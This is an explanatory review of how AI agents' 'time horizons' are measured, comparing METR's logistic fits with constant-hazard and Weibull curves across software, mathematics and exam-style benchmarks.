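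In a note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors agrees that people often overstate the precision of the measurements. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also says the small dataset was good enough for its original purpose, measuring a trend over several orders of magnitude, but became a problem as models improved and METR ran short of tasks longer than 2 hours.

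### Does the horizon add anything to plain accuracy?

The critique also argues that a time horizon may provide little more information than an ordinary benchmark score. Its author calculated each model's horizon from its overall accuracy on HCAST, assuming a slope of 0.7 for every model and ignoring which tasks the model had passed. The horizons still followed the familiar exponential trend. The author notes that, under this method, a model could fail the short tasks and pass the long ones and still get the same horizon.

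METR had already tried this shortcut on its own suite, using a slope of 0.6. The results were usually within 25% of the full method's, and always within a factor of two.

A hypothetical suite has 100 tasks, with human completion times spread evenly over ten doublings from 1 minute to about 17 hours. If a model passes 70 of them, and mostly passes the shorter ones, its horizon is seven doublings above 1 minute, or 128 minutes. Converting a score to a horizon relies on the model mostly passing the shorter tasks, but can't be used to test whether it does.

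A METR employee, speaking for themselves, made much the same point in reply to the critique. They attributed the exponential trend to three facts: the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, models' raw scores improve at a roughly steady rate, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks. The third fact makes a single number in minutes a reasonable summary of a model's performance. They also fitted a different curve and still got an exponential trend.

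Measuring models by human time changes how large the differences between them look. One commenter put the overall scores of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 66%, 70% and 75%, while METR's original horizons for them were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. The horizon roughly doubled from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, although the score rose by only 5 points, which is eight or nine tasks out of 170 if all count equally. Whether Opus 4.5 is "twice as capable" depends on whether a doubling of human time is a natural unit of difficulty, which can't be determined from the fit.

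### Unseen task families

When METR tested its curves on unseen task families, curves with the same slope for all models predicted best, measured either by squared error or by the probability they gave to the actual results. METR had first tried moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average. The further it moved the slopes, the better the predictions became, so it gave every model the same slope.

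On this suite, the best guess is that success declines with human time at the same rate for weak and strong models, and that a better model has the same curve shifted toward longer tasks. The slopes may differ a little, but about 80 task families are too few to show it, since a given model always passes or always fails many of them.

A common slope also has a consequence for the argument about accuracy. When the slope is fixed, maximum likelihood picks the horizon at which

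$$\sum_t w_t\,(S_t - p_t) = 0$$

Here S_t is the model's success rate on task t, p_t is the rate the curve predicts, and w_t is the task's weight. The predicted weighted total must equal the observed one. The equation uses only the model's weighted overall score, so two models with the same score get the same horizon, regardless of which tasks they passed. The critique is therefore right that each AI model's horizon is a converted accuracy score in the version of METR's model that predicts best. The information about human time is in the common slope, which METR estimates from all the AI models together.

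All the curves that METR compared use human time, so the test doesn't measure how much human time helps. Several of the curves predicted almost as well as the best one. A comparison with a rule that ignores human time, such as predicting the model's average success rate for every task, would show how much of the accuracy comes from knowing how long the task takes humans.

With the common slope, METR's published figures imply roughly 8 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the analysis, compared with about 12 hours in METR's standard fit.

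### Which tasks are in the suite

The choice of tasks affects the horizon estimates at least as much as the choice of curve. Most of METR's tasks are secret, but 34 of the 228 have public descriptions or solutions, including all five RE-Bench tasks. When METR recalculated the horizons without these 34, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, some up and some down, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

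Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Four of its tasks account for most of the difference between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor on the public tasks:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2 to answer questions | 0% | 100% |
| Solve coding problems in Rust with GPT-3.5 | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best model size from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

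These tasks are public, so the model may have seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR thinks the scores are genuine, since Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems, where the aim is to make a number as high or as low as possible. If the scores are genuine, they are stronger evidence against human time as a predictor, because the model does far better on these tasks, which METR rates at 8 hours each, than on other tasks of about that length. Opus 4.6 would have had a longer time horizon on a suite with more optimisation problems among its long tasks.

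Moving from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 changed horizons by similar amounts. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or human time of another 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR also changed the software it uses to run the agents, but it attributes most of the difference to the tasks and to random variation. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

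The additional tasks made the measurements more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an unusually easy set of tasks tends to raise every model's result.

### SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also tried their method on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using published results for six models and the annotators' time estimates. The horizons differ a lot from those on METR's own tasks:

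| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min | 0.8 |

The models rank almost identically on the two benchmarks, but their time horizons differ, especially for the weaker models. The SWE-bench horizons for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 are extrapolations, because both are shorter than the 3.9 minutes that METR assigns to the easiest tasks.

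The whole pattern could be explained by human time estimates that are too low for the easy tasks. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on such tasks, and using that figure instead of 3.9 would raise the two lowest horizons by a factor of eight or more, enough to close the gap. It would matter much less for o1, whose horizon lies between the middle groups. Four timed tasks are too few to be sure, however. Until someone times more of them, SWE-bench Verified supports the claim that longer tasks are harder for models, but not that a horizon in minutes carries over from one software benchmark to another.

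Liu and colleagues found a link between difficulty and human time on METR's tasks, then used it to predict how long the SWE-bench Verified tasks take people. They report that the predictions agree well with the annotators' time bands, but these bands are so broad that a prediction can be wrong by a factor of two or three and still fall in the right one.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost credibility as a measure of useful work. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' solutions that pass the benchmark's tests. A time horizon based on those tests may therefore be considerably longer than one based on code that maintainers would accept.

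### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork, is the clearest exception among software benchmarks. It records what each job paid, over $1 million in total. METR reports that o1's success had no significant correlation with price, although one would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and models to fail them more often. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem to require much the same skills as HCAST and SWE-bench Verified. In a January 2026 note for METR, the author wrote that he still didn't know the reason.

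Price is an imperfect measure of human time because it also depends on how urgently a client needs the work, how well the client judged the job in advance, and what freelancers will accept. The result may reflect freelance prices more than the relation between time and success. Timing programmers on a sample of the jobs would show which explanation is right. For now, METR advises against using price to measure what a model can do.

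### Newer coding benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2026 have begun to include human times for coding tasks from the start. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) introduced HST-Bench, a set of search and coding tasks. At least three computer science graduates independently solved most of the tasks, each starting a stopwatch after reading the task once. For the hardest programming puzzles, the benchmark uses published time estimates instead. The graduates' times agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Good agreement makes it easier to tell whether a poor prediction comes from bad timing or from a real difference between what people and models find hard.

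*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 much longer tasks, including rebuilding software libraries and copying whole products, which would take experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours each. Thirteen combinations of agent and model made five attempts at every task, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. The benchmark can test whether agents ever succeed at tasks beyond the 30-hour limit of METR's suite. It is less useful for measuring how success declines with human time, because all the times are estimates and the longest task is only ten times as long as the shortest.

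## What shape does the decline take?

METR's logistic curve is one of several that fit the results about equally well. The curves nearly agree for tasks close to an agent's 50% horizon and differ most for much shorter or longer tasks. They also suggest different reasons why agents fail.

### Three curves

In the formulas below, p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50% horizon.

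$$\text{Logistic:}\quad p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

$$\text{Constant hazard:}\quad p = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

$$\text{Weibull:}\quad p = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^{k}}$$

The logistic formula is METR's curve in a different form, with β measured in natural logarithms. It assumes that each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by the same factor, and it doesn't describe what happens during a task.

The other two curves come from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far. For AI agents, the time is how long the work would take a person, however fast the agent does it. At a hazard rate of 1% per minute, an agent has a 1% chance of failing on each piece of the task that would take a person a minute.

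In the constant-hazard curve, the hazard rate (the chance of failing at each moment, given no failure so far) stays the same throughout the task, so doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, k. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, rises if k is above 1, and is constant if k equals 1. With k = 0.7, the hazard rate drops by about 19% each time the completed work doubles.

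For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a logistic slope of 0.6 per doubling (β = 0.87) and a Weibull shape of 0.7, the curves give these predictions:

| | Logistic | Constant hazard | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 minute | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Success at 15 minutes | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Success at 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 4 hours | 23% | 6% | 16% |
| Success at 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% | 5% |
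| 80% horizon | 12 min | 19 min | 12 min |
| 99% horizon | 18 s | 52 s | 9 s |

### The half-life

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the constant-hazard curve for AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explains the curve by suggesting that a task may consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them ends the attempt. An agent with a one-hour horizon would have a 98.9% chance of getting through each minute's worth of work, because 0.989^60 is about one half. The total length sets the chance of success, so the result is the same whether we treat the hour as one task or as six 10-minute tasks.

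The 50% horizon is then a half-life. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do that twice to finish a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both days. Ord also took the fit as a sign that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, since a mistake that the agent later repairs doesn't end the attempt.

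The constant-hazard curve has only one adjustable number, so the ratios between horizons are fixed. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had found an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But the models in their study generally had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, compared with about three times under a constant hazard. Errors in the human times and METR's old penalty on steep slopes both flatten the curve, so they may account for part of the difference.

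Ord drew his exponential curves over METR's published charts and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic ones, better for some models and worse for others. He didn't run a formal comparison but called for one.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, later tested the same curve on an online collection of mathematics problems that people solve by programming. They sorted each AI system's problems into six groups by human time and fitted an exponential to the groups' average success rates. The median R² across 22 systems was 0.92, but it was 0.47 for GPT-5.1. They excluded groups with no successes from the fit, which removes some of the best evidence about the curve's shape for the problems that take people longest.

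Holmes and Schmitt also doubt that Ord's mechanism explains their result. Solving a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical shortcut, and little work remains after that which could go wrong. An exponential can therefore fit well even when a long chain of subtasks is unlikely to have caused the failures.

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the web version of Ord's paper, adds that halving the hazard rate at every point of a task would double every horizon, whether 50%, 80% or 99%. This is true only if the hazard rate is constant, though the paper presents it as true of any curve. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.7, halving the hazard rate would multiply every horizon by about 2.7, and on a logistic curve the factor would differ from one horizon to another. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was doubling every 212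 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. On any of the three curves, such similar doubling times mean that newer models have a lower hazard rate at every stage of a task, not just the later ones. The similarity also fits METR's finding that curves with a common slope predict unseen task families best.

### A falling hazard rate

Ord noticed in 2025 that people's results didn't follow his curve. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. He suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also pointed out that the human results combine people of different abilities, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

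In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data for AI models and people. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every AI model, so the hazard rate appeared to fall as tasks went on. This convinced Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He reports that k clusters around 0.6 for the AI models and is 0.37 for people. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for the strongest models as 0.6 to 0.9.

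Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always lets a curve fit at least as well. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they attempted much the same tasks. If something about the task suite makes the curve too flat, it will do so for all of them.

Newer models had lower hazard rates overall but about the same k. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k, since it combined a very long 50% horizon with an average 80% horizon. Its k was similar to other models', which puzzled him, and he thinks noise may be the reason.

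The human value of 0.37 matches the earlier observation well, giving 22% success at 12 hours for a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours. But it also implies that a person with a one-hour horizon would fail about 14% of one-minute tasks, which is hard to believe of a skilled professional. The value is probably low partly because baseliners differed from one another and some gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

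### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Ord cautions in a footnote to his 2025 paper that some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time. If so, the combined curve would show a falling hazard rate even if the rate were constant within every task. This caution also applies to Hamilton's result.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 4 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent would succeed on 73% of 15-minute tasks, 45% of 1-hour tasks and 25% of 4-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate that gave 45% at 1 hour would give 4% at 4 hours.

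The average hazard rate starts at about 2.5% per minute and falls to 0.6% after an hour's worth of work, even though the agent doesn't change during any of the tasks. The rate falls because the agent has by then failed most of the hard tasks, so most of the remaining attempts are at easy ones. The mixture's 80% horizon is about 10 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 45, a ratio of 0.22, which is within the range that Kwa and colleagues observed.

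Zhao proves that this problem is general. Any logistic curve with β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. The same curve could also come from a different mixture of tasks whose hazard rates rise as the agent works. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two mixtures, because their curves would be identical even if measured perfectly. For a logistic curve, β is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

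### Evidence from repeated attempts

Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that passes half of all one-hour tasks might have an even chance on each, so two attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. Or it might always pass half the tasks and always fail the others, so both attempts would succeed 50% of the time.

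Zhao estimates how the hazard rate changes within a task by comparing the chance of passing a task twice with the chance of passing a longer task once. Two attempts at a task involve twice the total hazard of one. If the rate is constant, doubling the task's length also doubles the total hazard, so an AI should be as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once. If the rate falls during a task, the longer task has to be more than twice as long for the chances to match, and if the rate rises, less than twice as long.

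The matching task was typically about 1.3 times as long for the five strongest models in METR's original data, and about 1.4 times as long for the ten strongest in Time Horizon 1.1. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that the models' hazard rates rise, whereas the Weibull fits suggest that they fall. The 95% interval excluded a constant rate for all five models in the original data and for nine of the ten in the newer data. When Zhao used only the newer data's tasks with measured human times, the interval excluded a constant rate for none of the ten. Zhao's main analyses found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model.

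These results depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length, which may well be false. Suppose each minute of work has a fixed chance of requiring something the agent can't do at all. Longer tasks are then more likely to contain an impossible step, so the average success rate falls exponentially, as in Ord's curve. But the agent always passes or always fails any given task, so Zhao's method would give a steeply rising hazard rate even though the real rate doesn't rise. GPT-5's results look partly like this, since on many tasks near its horizon it passes either every attempt or none.

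Zhao also accepts that the result could mean difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. AI assistants did much of the preprint's mathematics and coding, and Zhao checked the results, so an independent replication would be useful. A better test would give agents the same task at several lengths.

### Watching errors accumulate

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a simple version of that test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and researchers can make it longer without making any step harder.

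If a model gets each step right with a constant probability q and never repairs an error, its 50% horizon in steps is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. This is Ord's mechanism with steps in place of minutes, and it is why a small gain in accuracy can greatly extend a horizon.

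However, the models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in over half of its runs.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the text was part of the problem. Accuracy was lower still when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Seeing their own mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones, so their hazard rate rose.

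Reasoning models largely avoided this effect, and most recent agents run on them. The rising hazard rate may therefore apply mainly to older systems.

The shape of the decline also depends on the kind of work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) separately measured the demands on a model that works through hundreds of steps. Recognition errors became more common in longer runs, mainly because the model failed to recognise items it had seen long ago or mistook new items for old ones. Errors in processing the current input stayed about level, and the model made no counting errors. The hazard rate may therefore rise in a task whose later steps depend on details from much earlier, but may not in one made of separate small jobs.

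*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the independence of errors at each step a useful starting assumption that experiments haven't confirmed. It finds that long runs tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

### Failures on very short tasks

METR's curve-fitting method gives occasional failures on easy tasks a lot of influence. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, and maximum likelihood heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. One failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten failures where it predicted 50%.

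The fit avoids this penalty by flattening the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks and raises it on long ones. This shortens the 80% horizon and, for a strong agent, lengthens the 50% horizon.

METR showed the size of the effect by counting every attempt Claude Opus 4.6 made at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6's was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, which has few long tasks to constrain the fitted curve.

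One of the paper's main authors points out in a note for METR that better performance on tasks a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the decline separately. He would prefer a flexible curve that can only go down as human time rises, but thinks the suite has too few tasks to fit one well.

### METR's comparison of curves

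In March 2026, METR compared its standard curve with 11 alternatives. One multiplied every predicted chance of success by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others used a common slope, the Weibull formula, or a curve that approaches 100% much more slowly. METR also tried fitting by squared error, which gives less weight to surprising failures. Several other methods used no formula, such as averaging success over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

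For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable alternatives, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most other models' horizons varied less. Compared with the standard curve, the alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

METR also used SIMEX, its method for estimating the effect of errors in human times, on several of the curves. It published the adjusted horizons for Opus 4.6 with the percentage changes, which give approximate values for the original fits:

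| Curve | 50% horizon, as fitted | 50% horizon, adjusted | 80% horizon, as fitted | 80% horizon, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, at most 99.5% success | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 15 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, common slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 35 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 14 min |

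The Weibull and standard logistic curves give almost the same 80% horizon, and their 50% horizons are within about 10% of each other, so the choice between them matters little here. Using a common slope makes a much bigger difference. After adjusting for errors in the human times, all four 50% horizons are within about an hour of each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how those errors affect each curve. However, the adjustment is very uncertain.

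On unseen task families, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits predicted nearly as well as the common-slope curve. Ord reports a similar result from Hamilton's analysis, where the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull.

### The ends of the curve

The choice of curve matters much more at high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's estimate. In the example of the agent with a one-hour horizon, the two estimates differ only by a factor of two, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the fitted slopes. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

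According to METR's note, measuring 99% horizons directly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than the whole current suite contains. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

A modest number of very long tasks could rule out some curves. On 20 unrelated tasks four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, the logistic curve in the example predicts about five successes, the Weibull curve three and the constant-hazard curve one. Chance can easily move the count by two, so these tasks would often distinguish the logistic curve from the constant-hazard curve but seldom from the Weibull curve. For Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon is about 12 hours, the tasks would have to be about 48 hours long, but the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

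## Does the relation hold in mathematics and exam-style reasoning?

A model usually answers an exam question in a single response, without tools, so it can't fail by getting one of many actions wrong. If human time still predicts success on these questions, the number of steps a task takes at a computer doesn't fully explain the relation.

METR's July 2025 analysis covered four benchmarks of this kind. MATH is a collection of competition problems in five difficulty levels, and Mock AIME imitates a 15-question American mathematics exam. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level, and LiveCodeBench of competitive programming problems. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on these benchmarks, close to their horizons on METR's software tasks. The human times behind those figures are much weaker than METR's timed baselines:

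| Benchmark | Source of the human times | Link between time and success |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | One METR researcher timed himself | Not tested |
| Mock AIME | Assumed from the exam's format | Similar slope for weak and strong models |
| GPQA Diamond | Average of two experts' times per question | Strong for a weaker model, weak for a stronger one |
| LiveCodeBench | Rule of thumb for three difficulty grades | Much steeper than on METR's software tasks |

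### How METR arrived at the times

For MATH, Thomas Kwa of METR built a small app and timed himself, without a calculator, until he had at least four examples at each level. He answered 24 of 28 questions correctly. Relying on one person is a limited problem, because a slow solver takes longer at every level by a similar factor, which shifts the horizon but not the slope. A bigger problem is that METR still lacks results on individual MATH questions, which it says it needs to test whether longer questions are harder for models. METR's slope of 0.6 assumes that they are, so a horizon calculated with it can't be evidence for the relation.

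METR estimated human times for Mock AIME rather than measuring them. Kwa, who had taken the real exam four times, estimated how a contestant should divide the 180 minutes among the questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times rise evenly on a logarithmic scale, the first question takes about 5 minutes and the last about 24. METR then divided each time by the chance that a strong contestant would solve the question, which it estimated at 98% for the first and 10% for the last. The result is the expected total time if people try the question one after another until somebody succeeds, which is about four hours for the last question.

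This adjustment stretches the range of times from a factor of 5 to a factor of about 49, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. The same drop in success between the first and last questions therefore looks 2.4 times less steep per doubling. METR didn't adjust the times for its own software tasks this way, so the two slopes aren't comparable. The Mock AIME fit is decent evidence that models fail more often on the questions the exam's setters meant to be harder, but how much more often they fail per extra minute depends on Kwa's assumptions.

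Kwa also used his own experience to estimate the LiveCodeBench times. He assigned about 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar exercises had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. GPQA Diamond has the best data of the four, with two expert times and each model's results for every question.

### A steep slope and a fading one

METR isn't confident in its LiveCodeBench times, but it doubts that errors in them explain the steep slope. The slope would match the one on its software suite only if hard problems took people about 40 times as long as easy ones, instead of 5 times. Working backwards from those figures gives a LiveCodeBench slope of about 1.4, which means that each doubling of human time divides a model's odds of success by about 4, compared with 1.8 on the software suite.

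METR suspects that hard problems are harder in ways other than length. A hard problem might depend on an algorithm that few people know, while an easy one needs only careful coding. Human time would then predict success very well on these problems even though length didn't cause the failures. It would predict success badly on long programming problems that don't require such knowledge.

A high score also implies a shorter horizon when the slope is steeper. A model that solves 90% of 20-minute problems would have a horizon of over 4 hours with a slope of 0.6, but about 1 hour with a slope of 1.4. METR saw this with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose high LiveCodeBench score implied a much longer horizon when METR assumed a slope of 0.6 than when it fitted the slope.

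On GPQA Diamond, questions that took experts longer were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, but not much harder for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR says the relation disappears as scores approach the benchmark's ceiling. It omitted individual results from its main chart where the slope of this relation was below 0.25, its usual cut-off.

### Why the relation might fade

The slope measures proportional change in the odds of success, so a high score doesn't flatten it by itself. Going from 99% to 98% roughly halves the odds, just as going from 67% to 50% does. But a model with a near-perfect score has few failures, so its slope is very uncertain, and a larger share of those failures are unrelated to human time.

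Faulty questions are an obvious source of such failures. Suppose two models both have a true slope of 0.6, one with a horizon of 20 minutes and the other with a horizon of 16 hours. Now suppose that one question in ten has a wrong answer key, so that a correct answer never counts. Ignoring lucky guesses, the results would be:

| | 10-minute questions | 40-minute questions | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
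| Weaker model, sound questions | 65% | 35% | 0.60 |
| Weaker model, one in ten faulty | 58% | 32% | 0.54 |
| Stronger model, sound questions | 98% | 94% | 0.60 |
| Stronger model, one in ten faulty | 88% | 85% | 0.16 |

The faults barely affect the weaker model's slope, but they push the stronger model's below METR's cut-off. They could therefore produce the GPQA pattern even if human time mattered equally for both models. METR proposed using item response theory to test whether faulty answers explain the low slope of OpenAI's o3-mini on GPQA. Experts could also recheck the questions that all the strong models miss, remove the bad ones and refit the curves. If the slope returned to about 0.6, faulty questions would explain the low slope.

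The questions may also cover too narrow a range of times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI models, replacing METR's straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

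If exam questions behaved the same way, many would fall on the flat part of the curve, but a flat stretch shared by all models would also have flattened GPT-4 Turbo's results. LiveCodeBench also has a steep slope over a similar range, about 8 to 40 minutes, although its times are guesses. The narrow range probably makes the GPQA slope noisier, as METR says, but it doesn't explain well why the slope fades as models improve. Adding science questions that take experts several hours would test this explanation.

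Questions may also be difficult because they require specific knowledge. An expert might spend half an hour on a GPQA question because it involves a long derivation, or because they have to reconstruct a fact from a neighbouring field. A model that has learned the fact can answer the second kind immediately. Once models can handle most of the derivations, their remaining failures may depend on which facts they lack, which expert time predicts poorly. Researchers could test this by giving the models the relevant reference material. If missing knowledge is the obstacle, this should fix many of the failures on both short and long questions.

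### Problems with public solving times

Project Euler comes closer to a real test, because the site publishes how long after a problem's release the fastest people solved it. Holmes and Schmitt used the geometric mean of the five fastest times for each of 50 problems released between May 2025 and April 2026. They compared these means with 3,840 attempts by 26 combinations of model, reasoning setting and, in some cases, a solving loop around the model. Times are measured from the problem's release, so later solvers may have started late. The five fastest probably started right away, but they are the best of a large field, and most strong solvers would need longer.

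Models succeeded less often on problems that took people longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the longest 50% horizon, 4.28 hours at its highest reasoning setting, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.38 hours and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.57. Only three or four problems took people longer than these horizons, and the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. The 80% horizons, between 1 and 1.35 hours, are based on many more problems. The two sets of horizons imply that the log-odds of success fall by about 0.7 to 1.5 with each doubling of human time, so time appears to matter at least as much here as on software tasks.

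The set-up around a model also made a large difference to its time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 0.56 hours when it answered a single prompt and 1.44 hours inside a loop built for Project Euler. For xAI's Grok 4 Fast, the horizon rose from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. Holmes and Schmitt caution that these aren't controlled comparisons, since the number of attempts and other details differed. But the human times were the same, so they can't explain the longer horizons.

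Other measures of how hard a problem is for people correlate less strongly with AI success. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.52 between human-oriented difficulty ratings of competition problems and average model accuracy. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.32 between the length of a mathematics problem's reference solution and the models' failure rate. The length of the problem's text had a slightly weaker correlation with failure rate, 0.28, even though the models were given the text and not the solution. Neither study timed people, so these results can't show whether completion time would have predicted AI success better.

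People's mistakes also don't predict the models' mistakes very well. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and models on programs deliberately made hard to read. For four small reasoning models, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy across tasks was 0.30 to 0.47. It was close to zero for models without reasoning training.

### Do models reason longer where people do?

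Other research compares human time with the number of tokens (words and word fragments) a reasoning model writes before it answers. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that models reasoned at greater length on problems that took people longer. The published study covered seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

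Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report correlations between human completion time and the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The average correlation within each kind of problem was 0.57, which leaves about two thirds of the variation in reasoning length unexplained. Across the averages for the seven kinds it was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89 for individual kinds.

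Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six of the seven kinds of problem. The human data for each kind came from 24 to 310 people and covered 20 to 144 problems. Correlations within a kind ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. They barely changed between low, medium and high reasoning settings, but this was a weak test because the settings changed the amount of reasoning only a little.

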